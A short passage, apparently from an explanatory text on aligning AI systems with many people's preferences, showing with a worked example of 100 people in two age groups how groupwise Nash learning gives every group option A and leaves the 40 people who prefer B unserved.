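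Someone must also choose the groups and the rule, and this choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the developer in the example divides the 100 people into two age groups of 50, each with 30 people who want A and 20 who want B. Groupwise Nash learning would give A to both groups, which treats the young and the old equally, but the 40 people who want B would never get it.
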